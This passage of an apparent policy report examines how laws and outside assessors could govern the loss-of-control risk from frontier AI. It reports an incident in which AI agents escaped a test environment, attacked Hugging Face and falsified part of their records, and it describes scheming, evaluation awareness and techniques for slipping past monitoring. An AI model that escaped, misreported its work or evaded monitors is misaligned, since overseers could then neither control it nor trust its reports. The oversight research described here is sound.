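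| Illinois's SB 315 | the same | the same as California | signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | none | voluntary, published in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | "evading control"; reportable incidents include "loss of control of such model" | the same as New York for catastrophic risk, none for a reportable loss of control | introduced on 23 July 2026, not passed |
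| AI Risk Evaluation Act | "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", among other behaviours | none for most of the behaviours | introduced in 2025, not passed |

The FRONTIER Act would displace all three state laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats then won both houses of Congress, and any bill the old Congress has not passed will lapse in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on frontier models but considers their timing and scope uncertain.

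The wording of the state laws leaves some gaps. "Evading" suggests a model that escapes the people in charge of it. If a faulty system ran a power grid and nobody could switch it off without blacking out a city, people would have lost control, but a lawyer could argue that the system had not evaded anyone. The laws also exclude lawful federal government activity, which might exempt military systems.

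The words "single incident" could also keep the law from covering some large harms. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act left them out, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes, but the sponsors added them to the bill. Suppose agents broke into 1,000 companies and did $2 million of damage to each. The damage would total $2 billion, but the law might not apply if a court treated each break-in as a separate incident.

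Hawley and Blumenthal's definition has the opposite fault of being too broad. It includes a system that deviates from its operators' rules or operates beyond the scope they intended. Read literally, this covers a chatbot that answers in French after someone tells it to use English. Stix and colleagues warn that unclear definitions could lead people to raise false alarms over minor events. The EU's wording seems better than either extreme because it depends on whether people can still control the model. As Stix and colleagues point out, it does not necessarily require the loss of control to be irreversible.

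Legislators might also leave out loss of control. Semafor reports that Senator Ted Cruz was working with two colleagues on a bill "to address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The text was not yet public and might cover other risks, but a law limited to those threats would not have applied to the July attack.

Even a well-written definition is hard to apply without a way to measure the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because no agreed method exists for evaluating loss of control. It also expects trouble over the term "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later nobody had settled which incidents were "critical" enough to report.

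### How much risk is too much

Legislators can let developers decide how much risk is acceptable, set a standard themselves, or require developers to prove that a model is safe enough before they proceed. The choice matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because the burden of proof then determines whether the model stays in use.

California, New York and Illinois require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but let it choose the risk thresholds and safeguards. An analysis by the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach". In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the reasoning behind it, which is that companies have much of the expertise, so they should design the safeguards and disclose their evidence while government checks their claims.

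The state carries the burden of proof under these laws. In New York, for example, the attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but must prove it did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to enforce compliance. A developer also has reason to promise very little, and it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise.

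The FRONTIER Act would add standards that the government sets. Officials would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and licensed outside organisations would assess whether the very large developers achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. In simplified form, a model passes if

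E(B) > p × H

where E(B) is the expected benefit, p the probability of the catastrophe and H the harm it would do. Suppose that a model has an expected benefit of $100 billion. At Stix and colleagues' price of $550 trillion for human extinction, the model would pass as long as its chance of causing extinction was below about 1 in 5,500. Ten such models could together carry a risk of almost 0.2%, and a more profitable model could be more dangerous and still pass. A fixed ceiling on the probability of disaster would avoid this, although assessors would still need some way to estimate the probability.

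A government standard can leave the burden of proof on the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but Trahan's office says the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the developer should win.

Under a licensing system, the developer would have to show that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use, much as a drug company must for a drug. It would do this in a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that governments might license the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development. None of the three state laws goes this far. New York forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement lists names, addresses,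 owners and contacts and need not mention safety. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make deployment conditional on compliance with an Energy Department testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring tests is still weaker than requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe.

There are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, so the outcome of a legal test depends on who has the burden of proof. If nobody can measure the risk, a developer that has to prove safety may never get permission, while a government that has to prove danger may never be able to stop anyone. One compromise would leave the burden on the government until a specified warning sign appeared, such as agents escaping from a test environment. The developer would then have to show that it was safe to continue.

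### Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face incident

SB 53 had been in effect for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, based on the start date in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). OpenAI would be a large frontier developer under the law because it earns far more than $500 million a year and its models presumably exceed the computing power threshold.

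The agents' conduct fits much of the definition of catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and they evaded OpenAI's control. Nobody died, and there is no sign of $1 billion in damage, but the definition covers foreseeable risk, not just actual harm. OpenAI therefore already had to have and follow a framework for managing such risks from internal use. If OpenAI promised in that framework to isolate dangerous tests and failed to do so, the state might have a case.

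The duty to report is much narrower. It applies only to a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines in four ways:

| What SB 53 requires | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | no reported injuries | no |
| harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | no deaths and no sign of $1 billion in damage | probably not |
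| loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | agents escaped, but there were no reported injuries | no |
| a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | agents falsified part of the record in about 7% of transcripts | arguable |

The deception clause has an exception for tests designed to elicit deception. This probably would not help OpenAI, because ExploitGym tested hacking. But OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, which was not one of its safety controls. It could also argue that such small falsifications did not materially increase the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could thus lose control of hundreds of agents, let them attack another company, and still reasonably argue that it owed California no report.

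The EU definition fits the incident better. For days OpenAI failed to direct its agents reliably, even though it could have shut them down by stopping the tests. The Code would require it to assess and mitigate this kind of risk even if nobody had been hurt. Whether OpenAI would also have to report the incident depends on the AI Act's separate definition of a serious incident. OpenAI might also avoid the Act's duties because they apply to models that companies put on the European market, and the research model was not on sale, although GPT-5.6 Sol was.

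The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the incident. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, and the Canary Institute interprets this as covering any escape from a test environment. Under that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report in late May, when its staff saw agents reaching the internet, about six weeks before the break-in. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and the institute wants Congress to add a definition that makes clear whether such escapes count.

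### Why the law should not wait for damage

In most cases, SB 53's duty to report begins after someone has been hurt. That is reasonable for dangers that cause many small accidents before a large one, but it works poorly for a disaster that can happen only once, because there may be no earlier damage to learn from and nobody can correct the law afterwards.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose ten developers each operate for three years without a catastrophe. Even if each developer had an independent 9.5% chance of causing one each year, a clean record would still occur about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). The record would therefore barely rule out a yearly risk of nearly one in ten for each developer.

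Fifty casualties or $1 billion of damage may sensibly describe what the law should prevent, but officials need to hear about much smaller events. An agent that escapes a test, steals credentials or interferes with monitoring provides useful evidence even if it does no damage. The FRONTIER Act requires reports of such events, since three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. Its emergency power is harder to use. To act on a minor incident before anyone had died, the Secretary would have to show that it pointed to an imminent catastrophe, and there is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control.

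Reporting harmless escapes also has drawbacks. The Canary Institute argues that no networked environment is truly secure, so escapes may be common and officials may get a great many reports. A developer could reduce the number by training its models not to try to escape. But it might instead, perhaps unintentionally, train them to try only when nobody is watching, and the two outcomes would look the same to outsiders.

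## Choosing who examines a developer

Someone from outside the developer has to examine its models and records and question its staff, because published frameworks and incident reports do not show how a model behaves when nobody is watching.

The people who do this work, called assessors here, differ in their legal powers. Evaluators test models or safeguards, usually with the developer's agreement. Auditors check a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. Inspectors have a legal right to enter, see and question. Almost everyone who examines frontier developers today is an evaluator. Nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* (2026), and more than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking for standards for the profession.

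### Government testing institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest public tester of frontier models. It grew out of a task force the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and it opened that November as the AI Safety Institute. Ministers renamed it in February 2025 and focused its work on security risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime. By late 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 models, some of them before release. Taxpayers fund it, so it doesn't depend on developers for income.

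Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. It can tell a developer about a flaw but cannot order a repair. Even the law that ministers plan for the institute would give it no right of access unless Parliament included one.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it to help industry with voluntary standards, test for national-security risks such as hacking and biological weapons, and assess foreign models. That September it published an evaluation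 of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also relies on voluntary agreements. Its budget is about $10 million a year, the figure Kornbluh contrasted with spending on drug safety.

A minister can easily redirect an institute that has no statutory basis, and could drop loss of control from its programme without a vote. Testing before release also misses models that nobody plans to release, such as the research model in the July attack.

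### A statutory inspectorate

An inspectorate's staff could enter a developer's offices, read its records and question its employees, and the law would punish a company that refused. No country is known to have such an inspectorate for frontier AI. The nearest thing is the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints. These powers apply more to documents and models than to premises. The Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many worked on other things, such as supporting research and helping businesses to use AI.

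A right of entry is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know what to look at. An inspector who cannot read a training log, for example, has to accept the company's explanation of it. Governments find it harder to recruit people with the necessary skills because their salaries are far below what frontier developers pay.

### Non-profit evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations, including about $17 million it received in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders. It has tested models from several frontier developers, but it has no legal powers, and developers decide how much it sees.

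Investigations are also expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave METR about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for its Hugging Face investigation, which METR used to read the transcripts. A charity that refused such help on principle would have to find the money elsewhere or read much less of the evidence.

### Private auditors and internal audit

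Companies that sell assessments can grow faster than charities, because each new client pays for more staff. Security consultancies, accounting firms and product-testing companies could enter the market. The developer normally pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. A private auditor gets its powers from a contract or from the law that requires the audit. It can withhold its approval, but it cannot make a developer stop a dangerous experiment.

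A company's own auditors have the best access, because they can watch an experiment as it runs and already have permission to see confidential material. The White House Accord calls for its signatories to have an internal team of this kind. But the company pays these auditors and can overrule them. If an internal auditor had agreed with the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June, no outsider could have objected. Internal audit also does little to reassure people who already distrust the company.

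### How many assessors it takes

Nuclear power and banking give some idea of what it takes to station public officials inside private companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. They work there full time, have access like an employee's, and can call in specialists from outside. Industry fees pay for most of the commission's work.

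Three people wrote the outside report on the Hugging Face attack. Large banks have many more examiners. In May 2012 The New York Times reported that about 40 examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and 70 staff from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, worked inside JPMorgan Chase. The bank had roughly 260,000 employees, or about 2,400 for each examiner.

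About five developers would count as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. Placing two resident inspectors at each would take ten inspectors, and placing a team the size of JPMorgan's at each would take 550. If each inspector costs $400,000 a year, including support and computing, the smaller force would cost $4 million a year and the larger one $220 million, about 22 times the American testing centre's whole budget.

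Neither number fits AI very well. A reactor's design changes little over decades, and its licence specifies much of what inspectors must check. An AI developer can change a model or its safeguards within days. Bank examiners do more similar work, since they judge how a company manages risks that change daily, but a frontier developer has far fewer employees and offices than JPMorgan. Twenty or thirty full-time assessors per developer would be a sensible starting point, though nobody has tried it.

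Where examiners sit also matters. In 2012 JPMorgan lost at least $6.2 billion on trades by its chief investment office. According to the same newspaper report, regulators had placed no examiners in that unit's offices in London or New York. A regulator would make the same mistake with AI if it put assessors beside the team that prepares public releases but none beside the people running internal experiments.

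### The skills the job needs

No single organisation is known to have enough people with all the skills needed to assess loss of control:

| Skill | What an assessor would use it for | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | finding out what a model can do and what it tries to do | developers, METR, Apollo Research, the British and American institutes |
| Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings | looking for goals or deception that its behaviour does not reveal | mostly developers, with some academics and small research groups |
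| Security | trying to break out of a test environment or steal a model | intelligence agencies, security companies, developers |
| Monitoring | checking that alarms detect misbehaving agents and that staff respond | developers, Redwood Research, the British institute |
| Incident investigation | reconstructing what agents did and why | METR, Redwood Research, computer forensics companies |
| Organisational audit | finding out who can stop a run and whether staff follow the written rules | accounting and certification firms, bank and nuclear regulators |

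Developers employ many of the people who know most about testing and interpretability. The policy world is small too. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report on California's law by Ziosi and colleagues, lists where its contributors have gone since working on it. One writer is now at Anthropic, another is at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser is at OpenAI. Hiring experts from one assessor only moves the shortage to another, so a state that wants assessors quickly will have to combine organisations and train people.

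### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for combining these skills. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, though they don't all endorse every claim.

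They define frontier AI auditing as outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep many details confidential and only experts can interpret them. Financial auditors solve a similar problem by reading a company's private accounts and publishing a conclusion.

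The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Loss of control belongs mostly under unintended behaviour, but the July incident was also a security failure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making, because someone who tests only one part can draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, if an evaluator had tested GPT-5.6 Sol only as customers use it, the safeguards would have been on, but OpenAI had switched them off for ExploitGym.

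Audits differ in how much confidence they justify, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

1. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. This is the best of current practice, and the proposal recommends it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
2. At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
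3. At AAL-3 the auditor takes still less for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes. Auditors do not yet have the technical means or the organisation to do this.
4. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. This is not feasible yet either.

The levels are useful mainly as a warning. When a developer announces that independent experts have checked its safeguards, the public may imagine something like AAL-4, but the best available today is AAL-1. A regulator that suspects a company of hiding a problem needs much more than AAL-1. Even AAL-4 would rule out deception only by the company, so an honest company could still pass on false reassurance if its own model had deceived it.

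Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically once a key assumption stops being true. Auditors would study slow-changing things like safety culture periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the fastest changes continuously.

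The proposal's preferred examiners are private auditors, commercial or non-profit, partly so that safety does not depend entirely on governments having enough expertise and moving quickly enough. A body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. To get developers to accept audits, the proposal relies a good deal on insurance and government purchasing rules. These incentives would work on a company that wants insurance or public contracts, but a reckless developer with patient investors could do without both, so a regulator would still need a legal requirement to make it accept audits.

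### What the law asks for so far

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

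The second exception is understandable, since a shortage of evaluators would otherwise hold up every release. But with the exception in place, developers lose little if the shortage continues. A government institute could solve this problem by agreeing to test any model that had no other evaluator available.

Illinois SB 315 includes an audit duty for large frontier developers. These developers write their own frameworks, so an auditor who checks a company's conduct against its framework can find broken promises but will pass a company that keeps weak ones.

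California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the two-tier framework that Governor Gavin Newsom signed into law on 9 September 2026.

Under AB 1405, the compulsory tier, nobody in California may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without joining a state registry. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs in order to comply with state law, so a purely scientific test of a model's abilities would probably not count. Applicants submit contact details, a description of their services, any certifications they hold and a written procedure based on recognised standards, but they don't have to pass an examination.

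Registered auditors may not audit their own earlier work or use anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years. An earlier version of the law made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. Licensed accountants in good standing are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules because their own board supervises them. That board has experience disciplining accountants but no particular expertise in AI models.

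SB 813 creates the voluntary tier. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors as "independent verification organisations" if they have shown that they can assess AI risks and choose suitable methods for doing so. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill called them "super-auditors" and named Fathom, a group that had a co-author on the Brundage paper, as the bill's sponsor.

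The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider each applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. A developer may pay the organisation at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity, among other things. The criteria refer to a model "in operation". That probably includes internal use, but a developer could argue that it excludes a model still in training.

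The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework". The main incentive for developers is legal. If someone sues over harm a model caused, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq takes this to mean an audit might count in the company's favour. It could also count against a company that ignored what its auditor found, so a developer with a known problem may prefer not to be audited.

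### California's plan to license auditors

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. It moved the deadline for the verification organisations' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and the opening of the registry from 2029 to 2027. It also told the Government Operations Agency to consult experts and recommend stronger laws within two months. One idea to consider was requiring frontier developers to keep a verification organisation on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

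The governor released the result, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) attributes the recommendations to an expert panel. However, the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes a report by the agency, which consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The document is therefore best read as the administration's policy proposal, informed by expert advice, rather than the finding of an independent commission.

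The report has no legal force, and its main proposals need legislation. Newsom is about to leave office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to act quickly on incident reporting and on the proposed power to shut down models, but he does not mention licensing in the statement that Jefferson Public Radio quotes.

Under the plan, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organisations would turn these standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The assessments would be compulsory and cover training, development and deployment. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or technical expertise, and might assign assessors to developers itself.

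Compulsory assessment would give a licence its value. At present, a verification organisation that loses its designation can keep working as an ordinary registered auditor, and its clients do not need a designated one. If only licensed organisations could do the required assessments, losing the licence would probably put an organisation out of business.

Revoking an assessor's licence may be too severe a penalty to use. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of very large accounting firms fell from five to four, and regulators have had reason to worry about losing another ever since. If California licensed three organisations to assess five developers and then revoked one licence, the other two would each have to take on 50% more work, in a field that is already short of staff. The state might therefore tolerate a poor assessor because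 it could not replace it. Smaller penalties, such as fines or bans on individuals, would help. Brundage and colleagues suggest separate endorsements for particular specialities, which would let a regulator stop an organisation from doing security work while still allowing it to test models.

The state would also need its own experts. A standard might require a developer to keep its agents contained, but the organisation that writes the test decides how hard the agents try to get out. If nobody in government can tell a demanding test from an easy one, the private assessors will in effect set the standard.

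### Which assessor suits which question

| Question | Best-placed assessor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can this model hack, deceive or copy itself? | government institute or non-profit evaluator | needs the developer to hand over the model |
| Could agents or thieves get through the security? | government institute with cleared staff, or licensed security company | a test covers only the attacks that the assessor thinks of |
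| Does the company follow its own framework? | licensed auditor | may not be able to object if the framework is weak |
| Is the company hiding something? | inspector | may need technical help to understand the evidence |
| What caused an incident? | inspector working with non-profit evaluators | the damage has already happened |
| Is today's training run behaving normally? | internal audit and monitoring staff | the company can overrule them |

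No assessor in the table could answer all these questions well, so a regulator will need several. A second assessor may also notice what the first one missed. If an auditor and an inspector each had a 30% chance of missing a serious fault, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss it 9% of the time.

Different assessors' mistakes will often not be independent. Two assessors who read the same incomplete logs can both overlook the same fault. Two agencies supervised JPMorgan, and neither had anyone in the unit that lost the money. SB 813 could make this problem worse by requiring the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable, which saves companies money but sometimes removes a second check. Each assessor may also assume that another has checked the difficult part.

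A mixed system therefore needs one public body in charge, with a legal right of entry and enough technical staff to question the other examiners' reports. This body could leave most model testing to institutes and non-profits, and most checking of procedures to licensed auditors. Its own inspectors would repeat some of that work without warning, using evidence they collected themselves.

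## Securing access to the developer's systems, staff and records

Until 2026, assessors usually saw only a finished or nearly finished model, which they tested over the internet by giving it questions and tasks. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it works badly for assessing the risk of loss of control, which depends heavily on how the company trained the model, what it lets its own agents do and whether anyone is watching them.

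### What testing from outside misses

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy group GovAI, makes the fullest case for letting assessors into the company. It points out that the danger from an internal agent depends on its surroundings, such as its task, permissions and the alarms around it. An assessor who only exchanges messages with the model sees none of these. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but the assessor could hardly check that the copy was accurate, and the original systems change constantly.

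A finished model can also hide what happened during training. Scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else, can increase partway through training and then seem to disappear because the model has learned to describe its reasoning innocently. An assessor who saw only the final version would find nothing wrong, but one with access to checkpoints, the versions a developer saves during training, could notice that signs of scheming had risen and then fallen suspiciously.

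Models also increasingly show evaluation awareness, the ability to detect that they are being tested. Charnock and colleagues cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being in a test about 2% of the time early in one stage of training and more than 20% later. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability and a capacity for deception could appear harmless to evaluators and behave differently in use.

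Developers can share more with outsiders without letting them inside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out as they work. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about how they use and monitor AI. This is much better than testing a public product, but somebody still has to check the companies' answers.

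### The first assessors inside

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the employee found several previously unknown weaknesses. An agent could change a single setting to make the system wrongly treat its activity as exempt from monitoring. A bug made the system miss the work of subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of its task. Simple tricks also fooled the monitoring models, even when METR warned them about the tricks.

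METR described one of these flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, which is probably the best evidence so far for having inspectors work inside the company. But the pilot was small. It covered only some of the monitoring, and METR did not report testing whether staff responded properly to alarms.

The next case was METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI first allowed the investigators two days on site, then agreed to two more visits, for six days in total. Being on site let them ask how OpenAI had assembled its data and obtain a fuller set of transcripts when the first set proved inadequate.

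The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had to work from transcripts, which lacked an estimated 10% of the agents' activity. There was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report except an agreed description of its scope and terms.

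In a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not reveal what OpenAI had cut from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

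In both tests of monitoring, one or two outsiders found serious faults within about three weeks. These results are a strong argument for access, and they should make regulators doubt monitoring that no outsider has tested.

### Seven choices in designing access

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. They write mainly about arrangements that developers join voluntarily, so some of their advice is less strict than a regulator's rules would need to be.

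Assessors could examine almost anything in the company, but the paper concentrates on risks from internal use and recommends covering at least three areas. The first is monitoring. Assessors would check whether it covers the important activity, recognises harmful behaviour and alerts somebody in time. High overall coverage can still leave important gaps. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic went unmonitored, yet the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the July attack. The second area is security controls and permissions. Assessors would instruct capable models to try to break out of their test environments and would check whether agents could obtain passwords or computing power that their tasks did not require. The third is alignment. Assessors would test checkpoints, sample the exercises used in training and ask whether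 today's methods will still work on the models expected in three, six and twelve months.

For the developer, the main drawback of a broad scope is having to expose its most sensitive systems. Alignment assessments could start with little disruption, because a developer can run an assessor's tests on its own checkpoints while training continues. Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial of the second area.

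**Means of gathering information.** The paper recommends that assessors use the developer's systems, question its staff and read its records, so that they can check each source against the others. They should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should have to give a specific reason for refusing any further request. Providing this access takes staff time, and test attacks on live systems can set off false alarms. Records also create a legal risk, because a court may later order the assessor to hand them over. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

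**Duration.** An assessment can last for a fixed period, run until the assessors have answered their questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed period is the easiest to plan for, but nobody knows beforehand how long the work will take. OpenAI's two days, for example, became six. Charnock and colleagues think continuous assessment is probably justified already because internal systems change so quickly. The developer would have to provide desks, supervision and staff time permanently. Until there are enough assessors for this, they suggest visits of flexible length.

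**Timing.** Assessors who are not present continuously can visit when the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or without warning. A developer that chooses the date may invite assessors only when it expects a good result, so the paper recommends regular visits, plus extra ones after serious incidents or major changes. However, assessors may depend on the developer to tell them that such an event has happened.

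Inspectors of nuclear materials, medicines and food often arrive unannounced. The paper gives only weak support to such visits for AI developers, because a developer might have to find staff at short notice or even pause a large training run. A regulator should value surprise more than the paper does, because a company that knows the date can tidy up its records and tell its staff what to say.

The agreement can set out what assessors may access, how information is handled, how the assessors stay independent and what legal protection they have. The paper recommends settling all of these terms before work begins, with a procedure for requesting more access later. It also proposes a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to sue assessors for honest work within the agreed scope. Negotiating all this takes lawyers' time, and the developer has to accept some requests it did not foresee.

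**Publication.** The public could be told nothing, told only that an assessment took place, or given a summary or a detailed report. The paper recommends a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could correct factual errors and redact narrowly defined secrets, but it could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable, and the assessors would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Such reports may embarrass the developer, expose it to lawsuits or help attackers. Under a weaker arrangement, an exit clause would let the developer block the whole report. People might then assume that the developer had passed simply because an assessment took place.

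**Escalation.** Assessors with a serious concern may have no agreed procedure for raising it, or they may be able to take it to a senior employee, the board or the government. The paper recommends making a senior employee formally responsible for the developer's response, sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board, and adding a route to the government as assessments mature. This gives the developer less freedom to decide how to handle bad news. In a compulsory system, assessors should be able to go to the government from the start, because otherwise a board that accepts too much risk can end the matter by ignoring it.

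### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced an arrangement much closer to this design than the pilots were. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

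Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the secret. Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.
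- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.
- In the highest tier, they have access like an employee's and similar publication rights. METR is the only member.

The first report from METR's team, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was an early test of the redaction terms. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate reason, and a safety-minded regulator might share it.

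Readers still have little means of checking the conclusions. A second expert opinion would be useful because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public at least knows what kind of evidence is missing, because METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

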